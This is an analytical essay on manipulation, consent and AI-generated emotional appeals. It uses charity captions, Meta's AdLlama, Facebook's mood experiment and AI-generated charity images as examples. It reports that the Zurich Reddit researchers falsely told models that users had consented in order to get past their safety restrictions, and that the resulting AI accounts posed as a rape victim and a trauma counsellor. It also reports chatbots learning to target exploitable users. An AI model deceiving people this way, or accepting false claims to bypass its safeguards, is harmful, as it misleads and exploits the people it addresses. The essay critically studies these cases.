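Klenk defines manipulation by why someone chose a method of influence. Persuaders choose a method because it helps people see reasons for doing something, while manipulators choose whatever works and give good reasons only when those happen to work best. He suggests asking whether the influencer would still have chosen the method if it had revealed no reasons. If so, the influence is manipulative.

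He uses "revealing reasons" to mean anything that helps people recognise and respond to the reasons they have, including pictures and displays of emotion. The influencer doesn't need to care about the audience's wider goals. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't necessarily manipulating anyone.

This account explains what the sexist politician and Gorin's patient liar have in common. Caption D also counts as manipulative on this account, even if it puts little pressure on readers and some of them deserve to feel guilty. The charity chose it because it drew the most clicks, and would apparently have done so whether or not the caption gave readers a reason to donate.

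But the charity would have published whichever caption won. If caption B had drawn the most clicks, it too would be manipulative, although every word of it is true and useful. The same would apply to caption A, which only describes the picture. This implication is hard to accept and is the most serious objection to the account. Klenk could reply that words alone don't determine whether a caption is manipulative. His example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation.

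The charity could avoid the problem by first rejecting captions that give readers no real reason to donate, such as C and D, and then testing the rest for clicks. If caption B won, the charity would not have been indifferent, because it would have rejected B if B had given no reasons. This seems a fair way to distinguish careful charities from careless ones, but a reader who sees only caption B can't tell which kind published it.

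Some philosophers doubt any definition will cover every case. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen compares manipulating people to operating machines. He lists features that make the comparison more apt, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and having effects the person does not want. Caption D has some of these features, so it would fall between clear manipulation and clearly acceptable influence. Cass Sunstein, in another 2025 book, also doubts that a precise definition is possible, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for regulation and proposes a legal right against manipulation.

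Barnhill recommends asking exactly what is wrong with a particular influence, whether or not everyone calls it manipulation. For caption D, the complaint is that it makes readers feel guilty about something that is not happening, and that the charity chose it without caring about this.

### Leaving out true facts

Caption B does not mention that the woman is safe with a neighbour. Suppose the charity left this out because it feared that readers would give less. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, would call this "rational manipulation" if five conditions hold:

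1. The charity is trying to persuade readers that they should donate.
2. It believes that this is true and justified.
3. It knows a true fact that readers might see as a reason not to donate.
4. It deliberately leaves the fact out because it thinks the fact would mislead them.
5. Readers have no compelling reason to expect it to do this.

The charity might argue that the fact really is misleading, because although the woman has somewhere to sleep, the beds are still ruined and £10 will still buy dry bedding. Breakey answers that readers are entitled to judge this for themselves.

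A ten-word caption can't cover everything, so a charity that leaves out one fact to make room for a more important one isn't manipulating anyone. Lack of space is a weaker excuse if the charity also leaves the fact off a long web page, or posts about the woman every week without mentioning it.

The fifth condition depends on what readers expect. Breakey does not count one-sided arguments from known advocates, such as salespeople, as rational manipulation, because their audience knows to look elsewhere for the other side. He thinks rational manipulation is still possible when expectations conflict, as with a doctor who recommends a treatment but also has to help the patient make an informed choice. A charity seems to be in a similar position. Readers know it wants their money, but many probably also trust it to tell them how the people in its photographs are doing.

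Wording can have a similar effect without leaving anything out. Gorin imagines an elderly patient who wants a scarce treatment that her doctor does not intend to provide. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky. Gorin considers this manipulation, but Breakey's definition excludes mere framing. A system that tests dozens of true captions could easily settle on wording like the doctor's, because it keeps whatever influences people most.

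### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In the flood example, people at the charity chose caption D. But when a company trains a model on clicks, as Meta did with AdLlama, the model may produce a guilt trip that nobody asked for. Most philosophers think manipulation requires some kind of intention, and AI systems are generally thought to have none.

Klenk's account can judge an influence by its function rather than by anyone's intentions. If the function of a "watch next" suggestion is to keep people watching, whether or not they have a good reason to, the suggestion is manipulative. In an article published on 3 February 2024, Klenk described models trained to influence people as a possible future development. Meta began its trial of AdLlama on 16 February. By Klenk's standard, AdLlama seems to manipulate, because its training rewarded words that were likely to get clicks, whether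 or not they gave anyone a reason to buy.

This answer may count too much as manipulation. AdLlama's captions would be manipulative even when they read "Free delivery until Friday", which is a good reason to order now. Klenk himself warns that generative AI could be manipulative by definition, which would make it impossible to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. It is also unclear whether Baidu's systems would count as manipulative, since they reward accuracy as well as clicks or sales. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing, but a system can give reasons more or less weight.

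Another answer is that only people manipulate, and AI is their tool. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a person and says they didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds odd because we usually think of manipulation as deliberate. We also blame manipulators, and it makes little sense to blame software. This answer directs attention to the companies that decide what to reward and the charities that publish the results.

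A manipulative-seeming caption can be published without anyone intending to manipulate readers. Klenk describes software that tests several designs and automatically adopts the winner. Someone who uses it may only want more sales and never look closely at the winning design. If this software published caption D, readers would feel just as guilty as if a cynical copywriter had written it. But if manipulation requires an intention to trick people, only the copywriter would have manipulated them.

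Baron's own requirement is weaker. She thinks it is enough to want people to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. The person who uses the testing software could easily meet this standard. But responsibility may be divided. If a model developer filters out false claims, a platform checks the advertisement and a charity reads it before publication, a guilt trip could still be published without any of them being clearly reckless.

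A compromise may be the most sensible answer. The encyclopedia lists proposals that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation. A caption could then be manipulative because of how it affects readers, while people would be to blame for the effects they could have foreseen. Williams and colleagues have shown that chatbots trained on simulated users' approval can learn to single out the users who are easiest to exploit, so a company that now rewards clicks alone has had warning of the risk.

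### What makes manipulation wrong

Harm, the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, does not cover every case. Suppose someone gives £10 after reading caption D, can easily afford it and never regrets it, and the charity spends the money on bedding. It is hard to see how the donor has been harmed. Harm makes manipulation worse, but few philosophers, if any, think it is the whole explanation, because manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits the person.

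Susser and colleagues think the deeper damage is to autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions for their own reasons. A donor who doesn't understand why they gave may have lost some autonomy, even if the money did good.

Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target. She also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since romance often involves a lot of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

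Manipulation can even support someone's autonomy. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He probably did the right thing, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Loss of autonomy can explain why only if a brief loss counts against what he did even though she ends up with more control over her life.

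A third explanation is that manipulation is disrespectful. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", useful for moving people whether or not they are good reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons and make it serve their own ends. Disrespect explains the wrong done to the £10 donor better than harm or lost autonomy does. The donor was free to refuse and lost nothing they will miss, but the charity used their conscience as a lever. Feelings that fit the facts are one way of responding to reasons, so a caption like B can make readers sad and still treat them with respect.

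Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. Caption C might violate a right not to be deceived, but it is less clear that anyone has a right not to be asked, "Would you leave her there?" Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use it all the time to ease awkward situations and calm each other's insecurities.

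They are probably right that many small manipulations are harmless, and showing someone caption D once is at most a minor wrong. But a charity that makes strangers feel guilty to get their money is not much like a friend being tactful.

Breakey suggests a useful check, the "sunlight test", of whether a method would still work if the audience understood it and agreed to it. Caption B would probably work just as well if the charity explained why it had chosen those words. But Caption D would probably do worse if the charity added that the woman was safe and that this question had got the most clicks. The test isn't conclusive, since some guilt trips work even when everyone recognizes them.

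### Does a good cause excuse it?

A good cause can sometimes justify manipulation. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Even then, a method that works without manipulation would be better, if there is one.

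The debate about nudges concerns less dramatic cases. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, meant to help people choose better without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, describe a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level. A charity could similarly argue that no caption is neutral, since even caption A may make the flood seem less serious than it was.

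Some influence is unavoidable, but people are still responsible for the influence they choose. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers are bound to bump into each other. That does not allow a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival out of the door just before it closes.

Susser and colleagues consider the cafeteria plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. They do not object to nutrition labels, which help people stop and think, and they accept that the benefits of a manipulative nudge may justify it. This defence helps the charity less, because the cafeteria benefits the people it influences, while caption D takes money from readers to help someone else. Helping flood victims is a good reason to ask readers for money, but it does not explain why the charity could not simply give readers that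 reason.

The debate about advertising is partly about how well manipulation works. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man tormented by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Robert Arrington (1982) thought advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Roger Crisp (1987) argued that advertising can be manipulative when it works by means other than informing people. Michael Phillips (1997) reviewed a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

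The small gain in the AdLlama trial, about two clicks per thousand views, gives Phillips some support. How much the size of the effect matters depends on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it harms people or reduces their autonomy, an advertisement that influences hardly anyone does little wrong. But if it is wrong because it is disrespectful, a failed attempt, like a lie nobody believes, can still be wrong.

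Weak effects also make it harder to justify manipulation by pointing to a good cause. In the invented click test, the charity would be trying to make 10,000 people feel guilty for 40 extra clicks, without knowing whether those clicks led to any donations. If caption D raised ten times as much money and the money saved lives, the case for using it would be much stronger.

Even then, Breakey would want the situation to be rare and urgent, with very high stakes. He warns that people tend to be too confident in their own beliefs and too ready to think that others need steering. A charity that depends on donations has another reason to overestimate how much good caption D will do. It can also ask for the same help with caption B, which gives readers a true reason to provide it.

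## Whose consent is needed, and can it be given?

An act that would otherwise wrong someone can be acceptable if they consent to it. Surgery, for example, is usually an assault if the patient hasn't given permission. If caption D ("Would you leave her there?") wrongs readers by using their conscience to influence them, it might not wrong readers who had agreed to that kind of appeal.

Most captions don't need readers' consent. Nobody has to agree before a charity puts up a poster, and caption B, which gives a true fact and a price, leaves readers as free as a poster does. Readers' consent matters when a caption influences them in a way they could reasonably object to. Consent also matters for the people whose clicks or profiles helped tune the caption, and for the person in the photograph.

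### What valid consent requires

Medicine and research on human subjects have the most developed rules on consent. Consent is valid only if people are capable of deciding, understand what they are agreeing to and what could go wrong, and are free to refuse. It covers only what they knew about, and they can normally withdraw it later. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that researchers must tell participants about a study's risks even when they are low.

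Accepting a platform's terms of service may be enough for a contract, but it meets few of these conditions and is weak evidence of what the person would accept. People click "I agree" under a long document that hardly anyone reads, often years before they see a particular caption. Even a careful reader is unlikely to learn from it that a charity will test several captions on them to see which makes them feel guilty enough to click. Refusing usually means giving up the account, and perhaps losing touch with friends on the platform.

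### Facebook's experiment on moods

A famous experiment relied on this kind of agreement. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the site's list of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether friends' emotions spread through posts alone. The software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

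People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand in their own posts. When the software hid negative posts, people used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues wrote that at Facebook's size, even the smallest effect would have affected hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

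The paper concludes that people came to feel their friends' emotions without being aware of it, but the experiment measured only the emotion they expressed in their posts. Nobody asked them how they felt or whether they had noticed anything. Some may have tactfully held back a cheerful post because their friends seemed gloomy, without feeling gloomy themselves.

The paper deals with consent in two sentences. Its argument is that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software counted the words and no researcher read anyone's posts, and that users gave informed consent by accepting that policy. At best, this argument covers the counting. The experiment also changed what people saw to find out whether their mood would change, and a promise about who reads the data doesn't establish consent to that.

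*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that after publication, one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from concerned members of the public, and both Facebook and the lead author apologised. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the American regulations for research on people. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal let the paper stand but expressed concern that people might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

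Facebook had a reasonable defence of the experiment. It already filtered every feed, because people's friends post more than anyone can read, and no user was entitled to a particular selection. It also wasn't obvious which feed would be worse for people, since some earlier writers had suggested that other people's happiness makes us feel bad. The effects were so small that the typical user probably came to no harm. But a gloomier week could matter to someone with depression, and the paper mentions no requirement for inclusion except viewing Facebook in English.

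### Hidden persuaders on Reddit

Facebook's users had gone online to see their friends. The members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, go there for arguments. They post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

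1. Software picked out posts that a model could answer without knowing recent news, and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply: generic, personalised, or modelled on comments that had won deltas in the past.
2. For a personalised reply, a model read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
3. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
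4. The winning reply went up under an ordinary-looking account after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but more than half were later missing from the forum, which left 478 to analyse. Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and replies in the forum's own style 9 per cent. Direct replies by people won one about 3 per cent of the time. The gap probably overstates the AI's skill, because the human figure includes hurried replies from anybody, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. A delta also takes almost no effort to give and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

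Some of the replies came from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, according to an announcement by the forum's moderators that the AI Incident Database archived as *META* (2025). The researchers had also told the models, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. Whoever wrote that instruction evidently knew that consent was an issue. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, its purpose was to get past the models' safety restrictions.

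The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. When the experiment became public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

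In their defence, the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The last point is a good one, since members had agreed to let strangers persuade them, but they had done so under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They also had no reason to think that a reply about surviving rape came from software. Someone who gives weight to a survivor's story is relying on testimony, and here there was no survivor. The invented lives are therefore closer to caption C, which lies about the woman's danger, than to caption D.

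Researchers may sometimes run a study without prior consent. Hurst would ask whether the risk is no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justifies doing without consent. Afterwards, the researchers must explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. She adds that anyone who does research in a community needs permission from whoever looks after it, as they would in a school. The Zurich team told the moderators about its study only after it had ended, and the moderators say they would have refused.

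Hurst says that, without hindsight, she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but she does not claim that she would have stopped the study. She says she might not have foreseen the false identities. She thinks the trauma stories would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk.

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but everyone had agreed to take part. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments whose consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory received corrections before they left. The Zurich team correctly objected that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. But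 their own results undermine the case for profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, because it raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

Even individual consent might not have been enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI comments, argues that such experiments can harm a community as well as its members, and suggests consulting the community first. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are not talking to bots. A loss of that trust would also affect members who never received an AI reply, and those who did receive one couldn't have consented for them.

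### Agreeing in advance

It is sometimes easy to consent to emotional pressure. Imagine a woman who wants to run three times a week, installs an exercise app and chooses the setting "be tough on me". On Thursday evening it sends her, "You promised yourself a run. Did you mean it?" This is a guilt trip much like caption D, but she chose the goal, she is the one who benefits, she knows who is sending the messages and why, and she can delete the app.

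It is harder to say whether her consent covers methods that work less well when she notices them. For example, the app might send its sternest messages at nine in the evening because it has learned that she gives in most easily then. Her consent can be valid even if she doesn't spot this each time. Patients in a drug trial can validly consent to not knowing whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because they know that this is how the trial works. The app could likewise tell her at the start that it tests messages, times them for when she is most likely to give in, and sometimes tries to make her feel guilty.

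Nobody can give informed consent to a method that stops working once they know, even in general terms, what it is. If the app invents a friend who has just overtaken her, asking her permission would give away the trick.

Withdrawing consent is also harder when people can't see what they would be withdrawing from. To help with this, the app could keep a record that she can read later and ask for her permission again every few months. Her permission would still cover only exercise, so the company would need to ask again before using the same nine o'clock weakness to sell her running shoes.

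People who use hidden methods of persuasion may need them less than they suppose. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks it had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the hidden chatbot could argue only when the subject came up and may have done much less arguing, but it still gives little reason to prefer stealth.

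A regular donor could make an arrangement with a charity much like the runner's, asking for urgent appeals whenever there is a flood. A stranger scrolling through a feed has made no such arrangement, and asking their permission to show them caption D would take longer than reading it and would probably spoil the effect. In practice, a charity writing for strangers has to use captions that don't need consent.

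### People whose clicks tune the captions

The invented charity found caption D by A/B testing, showing different versions to different people at random and keeping the one that did best. Companies do this constantly. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) mentions that Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks. The Common Rule does not usually apply to such tests, because they aren't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The article points out that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had altered people's moods purely for its own purposes. A company that publishes its findings therefore invites criticism that a more secretive one avoids, even though users have the same experience.

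Most A/B tests are harmless. If a charity could properly show either caption A or caption B to everyone, choosing between them at random wrongs nobody. This reasoning fails if one of the versions is unacceptable in itself. If caption C is a lie, running a test doesn't make it acceptable to show it to ten thousand people.

A test also records how people respond, and companies can use that record to train a system that writes for others. Someone who clicks on caption D just to stop feeling guilty helps train a reward model to favour captions that cause guilt, and the next one may go to a stranger. Few people would knowingly volunteer for that, but consent gives them little control over it. Meta trained AdLlama on the behaviour of so many people that one user's refusal would have made practically no difference to the model. Opting out can protect someone's privacy, but only a decision on behalf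 of many users, such as a rule about what companies may reward, can change what the system learns.

Personalisation raises a further problem, because a system can infer things that people never chose to reveal. Members of r/ChangeMyView had published their last 100 posts, but not the profile a model built from them. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science* describes "psychological targeting", which predicts people's personality from data such as Facebook likes and uses it to influence what they buy. People who let friends see that they like a band's page have not thereby agreed to an assessment of how anxious they are.

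Inferring emotions could be even more intrusive, since moods change from day to day. A system might infer from someone's recent searches that they have just lost a parent, and pick that evening to show them an appeal about abandonment. Terms accepted five years earlier can't count as consent to this. The inference could also be wrong, and people can't correct a profile they have never seen.

So far such profiles don't seem to help much, either on Reddit or in the earlier tests with pictures, which is one more reason not to build them without people's consent. If they improve, consent will matter more, because profiles that reliably show who gives in to guilt would make those people easy to exploit.

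Online communities disagree about how much consent researchers need to study what people have posted. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView praised OpenAI for testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum rather than experimenting on members, although individual members had apparently not agreed to that either. By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that members of r/schizophrenia objected when British researchers analysed their posts without asking, even though the researchers had anonymised them. Both reactions make sense, because reading what people have written is less of an imposition than trying to change their minds, but posts about a diagnosis deserve more care than posts about teachers' pay.

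### The woman in the doorway

The person with the most at stake in a charity photograph may never see the caption. The woman in the flooded doorway might agree to a picture of the flood damage but not to caption C, which tells her neighbours that she is about to die, or to caption D, which uses her to accuse strangers. Her consent should therefore cover the words as well as the picture. If a model writes 40 captions, the charity could show her only the few it plans to publish, or agree with her on what the captions must not claim.

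She may also find it hard to refuse, since the charity asking for her picture is the one handing out dry bedding. The charity should make clear that she will get help whether or not she agrees.

Editing photographs with AI also raises questions of consent. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026), by the founder of a film company that works for charities, describes a survey of 116 people and longer interviews with 11 charity communications staff. Organisations were using AI to extend the edges of photographs, change the lighting and remove backgrounds, and didn't think of this as using AI. Bracegirdle objects that the people in the pictures hadn't agreed to the alterations or to having their images uploaded to software that might train on them. The uploading seems the more serious complaint. Brightening a dark doorway hardly requires asking the person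 again, but extending the picture might, because the software could add floodwater that was never there.

### Pictures of people who do not exist

A charity can avoid all these questions by generating a picture of a flood victim. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) note in *The elephant in the room* that a photographer can cost thousands of dollars and take days to arrange, while an AI picture takes minutes, protects people's anonymity and requires nobody's consent. But when they asked the image generator Midjourney for doctors helping children in Africa, one result showed an elephant as the doctor. They think this was predictable given the millions of stereotyped pictures already in circulation, and doubt that cleaning up the training data would solve the problem.

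A later article by some of the same researchers, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), calls the result "poverty porn 2.0". The original term refers to pictures that sensationalise poor people's suffering or treat them as objects of pity. Many aid organisations had stopped using such pictures after years of criticism. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* summarises the article's finding as a worrying trend of global health campaigns using AI to revive the same stereotypes. According to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*, Alenichev has collected hundreds of examples and says organisations like them because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent and everything". On this argument, the missing consent is part of the problem, because no real person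 in a generated picture could have refused to appear, yet the picture can demean poor people just as a photograph can.

The University of East Anglia's report *Artificial Authenticity* (2026) examined 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, and nearly 70 per cent of all the images were meant to look like photographs. About 85 per cent were labelled as AI-generated. The researchers also analysed more than 400 public comments, of which 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI, 122 were about the technical quality of the pictures, and only 80 discussed the cause.

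The report concludes that AI images draw attention away from the people a charity is trying to help. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it without a similar count of comments under ordinary charity photographs, because those commenters may not discuss the cause much either. Commenters are also a small, opinionated part of the audience, and someone who complains about an image hasn't necessarily given less.

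Defenders of synthetic images say these images spare real people from exposure. In Bracegirdle's survey, privacy was the most common reason for using them, especially among organisations that work with children or survivors of abuse. A photograph can identify a survivor to neighbours or an attacker, and posing for it can bring back the experience. The East Anglia researchers found that some commenters welcomed AI for this reason, while others rejected the pictures because they wanted to see a real witness.

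Bracegirdle answers that replacing a person with an AI image does not protect them, because the replacement is a composite of biased older pictures. But a survivor whose face never appears is certainly safer from recognition, whatever is wrong with the substitute. Her privacy is a reason for the charity to leave out her face, but not to replace it with a realistic artificial one. A drawing would protect her equally well, and Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), advice from a British network of aid organisations, says that clearly stylised images tend to be better received than imitation photographs.

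AI can also be used to make pictures in collaboration with the people they show. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, praises a project by the charity Breast Cancer Now, which created pictures of women with incurable cancer in the futures they imagined if they had more time.

A caption that is true of a real person can also become false under an AI-generated picture. "The water took her children's beds" is true of the woman in the doorway, but a generated woman has no children who lost their beds, so the caption is false unless the charity explains that the picture illustrates a real family's story. Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) notes the East Anglia report's warning that, without that explanation, people may give money because of fabricated evidence.

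### Can a picture of nobody wrong a group?

Benest argues that charities' images of invented people still objectify the peoples and places they represent, and that charities are exploiting those peoples' experiences. One objection is that consent is for individuals to give, and these images show no real individual. Novelists invent flood victims without asking real victims for permission, and few people think this is wrong.

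Unlike a novelist, a charity asks for money on behalf of real people and tells the public what they are like. *Equitable imagery in global health* describes how pictures of passive, helpless recipients shape the priorities of donors and policymakers. If a charity raises money with a demeaning picture of flood victims, the picture may harm actual survivors. Officials might, for instance, plan the rebuilding without consulting them because they seem incapable of planning it themselves. Each of those survivors has a complaint, whether or not a group has feelings or rights of its own. Benest does not measure how much harm of this kind AI images do. A single picture probably does very little, but a stock library full of them could do more.

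This complaint applies equally to real photographs. In *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, people with depression and young people discussed both kinds of picture. The study found that both kinds reproduced stereotypes, but participants tended to reject the AI pictures. The researchers interpret this rejection partly as a bias against AI. People might dislike a charity's generated picture because of how it was made, even if it were more respectful than many photographs.

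If a group can have a complaint, who could consent for it? A school has a head teacher and r/ChangeMyView has moderators, but nobody has a similar role for everyone who has been through a flood. The East Anglia researchers recommend involving local communities in writing the prompts and approving the final images. A dozen flood survivors could tell the charity that the water looks wrong or that the woman looks pathetic, and the charity would be foolish to ignore them. But they could not give permission for all the others, so their objections should carry more weight than their approval.

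## What happens when emotional persuasion becomes cheap and common?

A charity that shows caption D ("Would you leave her there?") to a stranger does that person a small wrong at most. The effects could be more serious if every charity, shop and political campaign in the person's feed can write thousands of such captions.

Having many versions helps because a good message is easier to recognise than to find. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proves this for a mathematical model of persuasion by information. Finding a persuasive message there is "NP-hard", which roughly means no known method can do it quickly in every case. Its recipient, however, can quickly see that it is convincing. Captions are much simpler than the hardest cases in the model, but most people would still find it easier to pick the best of 40 captions than to write it.

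Writing captions may now cost almost nothing, but testing them on real readers still costs money. Suppose one caption gets clicks from 3.0 per cent of viewers and another from 3.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a charity must show each caption to about 30,000 people. Testing 1,000 captions this way takes 30 million views. At an advertising price of £10 per thousand views, that would cost £300,000, though software that discards weak captions first would reduce the bill.

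With smaller tests, the charity may be choosing the luckiest caption. If it shows 1,000 equally good captions to 10,000 people each and expects about 300 clicks per caption, the top one will probably get around 355 by chance. In the earlier invented test, caption D beat caption B ("The water took her children's beds. £10 buys dry bedding.") by 340 clicks to 300. Two equally good captions would differ by at least that much about one time in nine, so the charity may have chosen a guilt-tripping caption that works no better than the factual one.

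### When every charity does the same

Suppose two charities compete for £100,000 that the public gives to flood relief each year. If their captions are equally good, each gets half. Testing captions costs £2,000 and makes a charity's appeals 20 per cent more effective. If only one charity tests its captions, the money divides 1.2 to 1, so that charity gets about £54,500 and the other gets about £45,500.

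| Who tests captions | Flood charity, after costs | Rival, after costs | Total left for relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Flood charity only | £52,545 | £45,455 | £98,000 |
| Both | £48,000 | £48,000 | £96,000 |

Each charity does better by testing, whatever the other does, but when both test, flood victims lose £4,000. Neither can safely stop alone, because its income would fall to £45,455. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

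Testing brings in an extra £4,545, so neither charity would test if it cost more than that. At £50, both would test and waste almost no money. But if guilt works best in the tests, readers will get guilt trips from both charities, which the old price would have prevented. Cheap AI could therefore reduce the financial cost of competition while increasing the emotional burden on readers. It could also put pressure on honest charities, since models can learn dishonesty from audience feedback.

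The example assumes that better appeals only move money between charities. If they increased total giving by more than £4,000, flood victims would gain. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked to an AI fundraiser gave more of a bonus they could have kept, so persuasion can bring in new money. But some of those people might otherwise have given that money to another charity later. Similarly, the gain in clicks in the AdLlama trial might be smaller if every advertiser used the better model, because advertisers who had it were competing with advertisers who didn't.

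Repeated appeals may also tire some readers. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw climate messages. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support action on climate change, while those who trusted it found the messages easier to read and became more supportive. If charity appeals work similarly, a flood of captions could please regular donors but drive away the people charities most need to win over.

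### Sad pictures on Facebook

Content farms, which have no cause to raise money for, publish large amounts of cheap material and earn advertising money from the attention it gets. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, September 2026) reports on a study of such material by Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest.

In *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi (2026) describes refreshing a Facebook feed until a suspicious picture of a doctor appeared, with a caption complaining that nobody had wished the doctor a happy birthday. Miskolczi then searched for similar posts and chose 12 public pages on themes such as religion and country life. The study includes 146 pictures that had visible flaws, such as misshapen hands, and that an online detector rated at least 60 per cent likely to be AI-generated. After removing suspected bots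 and meaningless entries, Miskolczi had 8,922 comments.

Old couples celebrating anniversaries appeared in 14 per cent of the pictures. Another 10 per cent showed elderly or poor people, with captions like "Would you like to sit down with them for a coffee?" That question is a gentler version of caption D, which is also hard for a kind person to answer with a no.

Most commenters responded warmly. Birthday wishes made up 22 per cent of the comments, encouragement 20 per cent and religious messages 17 per cent. Only 269 comments, or 3 per cent, mentioned AI or fakery. Another 151 insulted other commenters for being fooled and 16 were ironic jokes, which brings the total to about 5 per cent.

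Setionago notes that the study can't establish how many people believed the pictures or whether anyone's views or behaviour changed. These figures don't mean that 95 per cent of viewers were fooled, because people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting, and some of the birthday wishes may have been jokes or habit. The search for pages also used the words "birthday", "no one" and "wish", which made birthday wishes more likely to come first.

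Miskolczi also attributes the comments to cognitive biases, but infers these only from what people wrote. For example, Miskolczi treats a remark about grandparents who were together for 70 years as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The commenter may simply have been reminded of their grandparents. The study had no comparison with real photographs, so it can't show that AI pictures are more deceptive.

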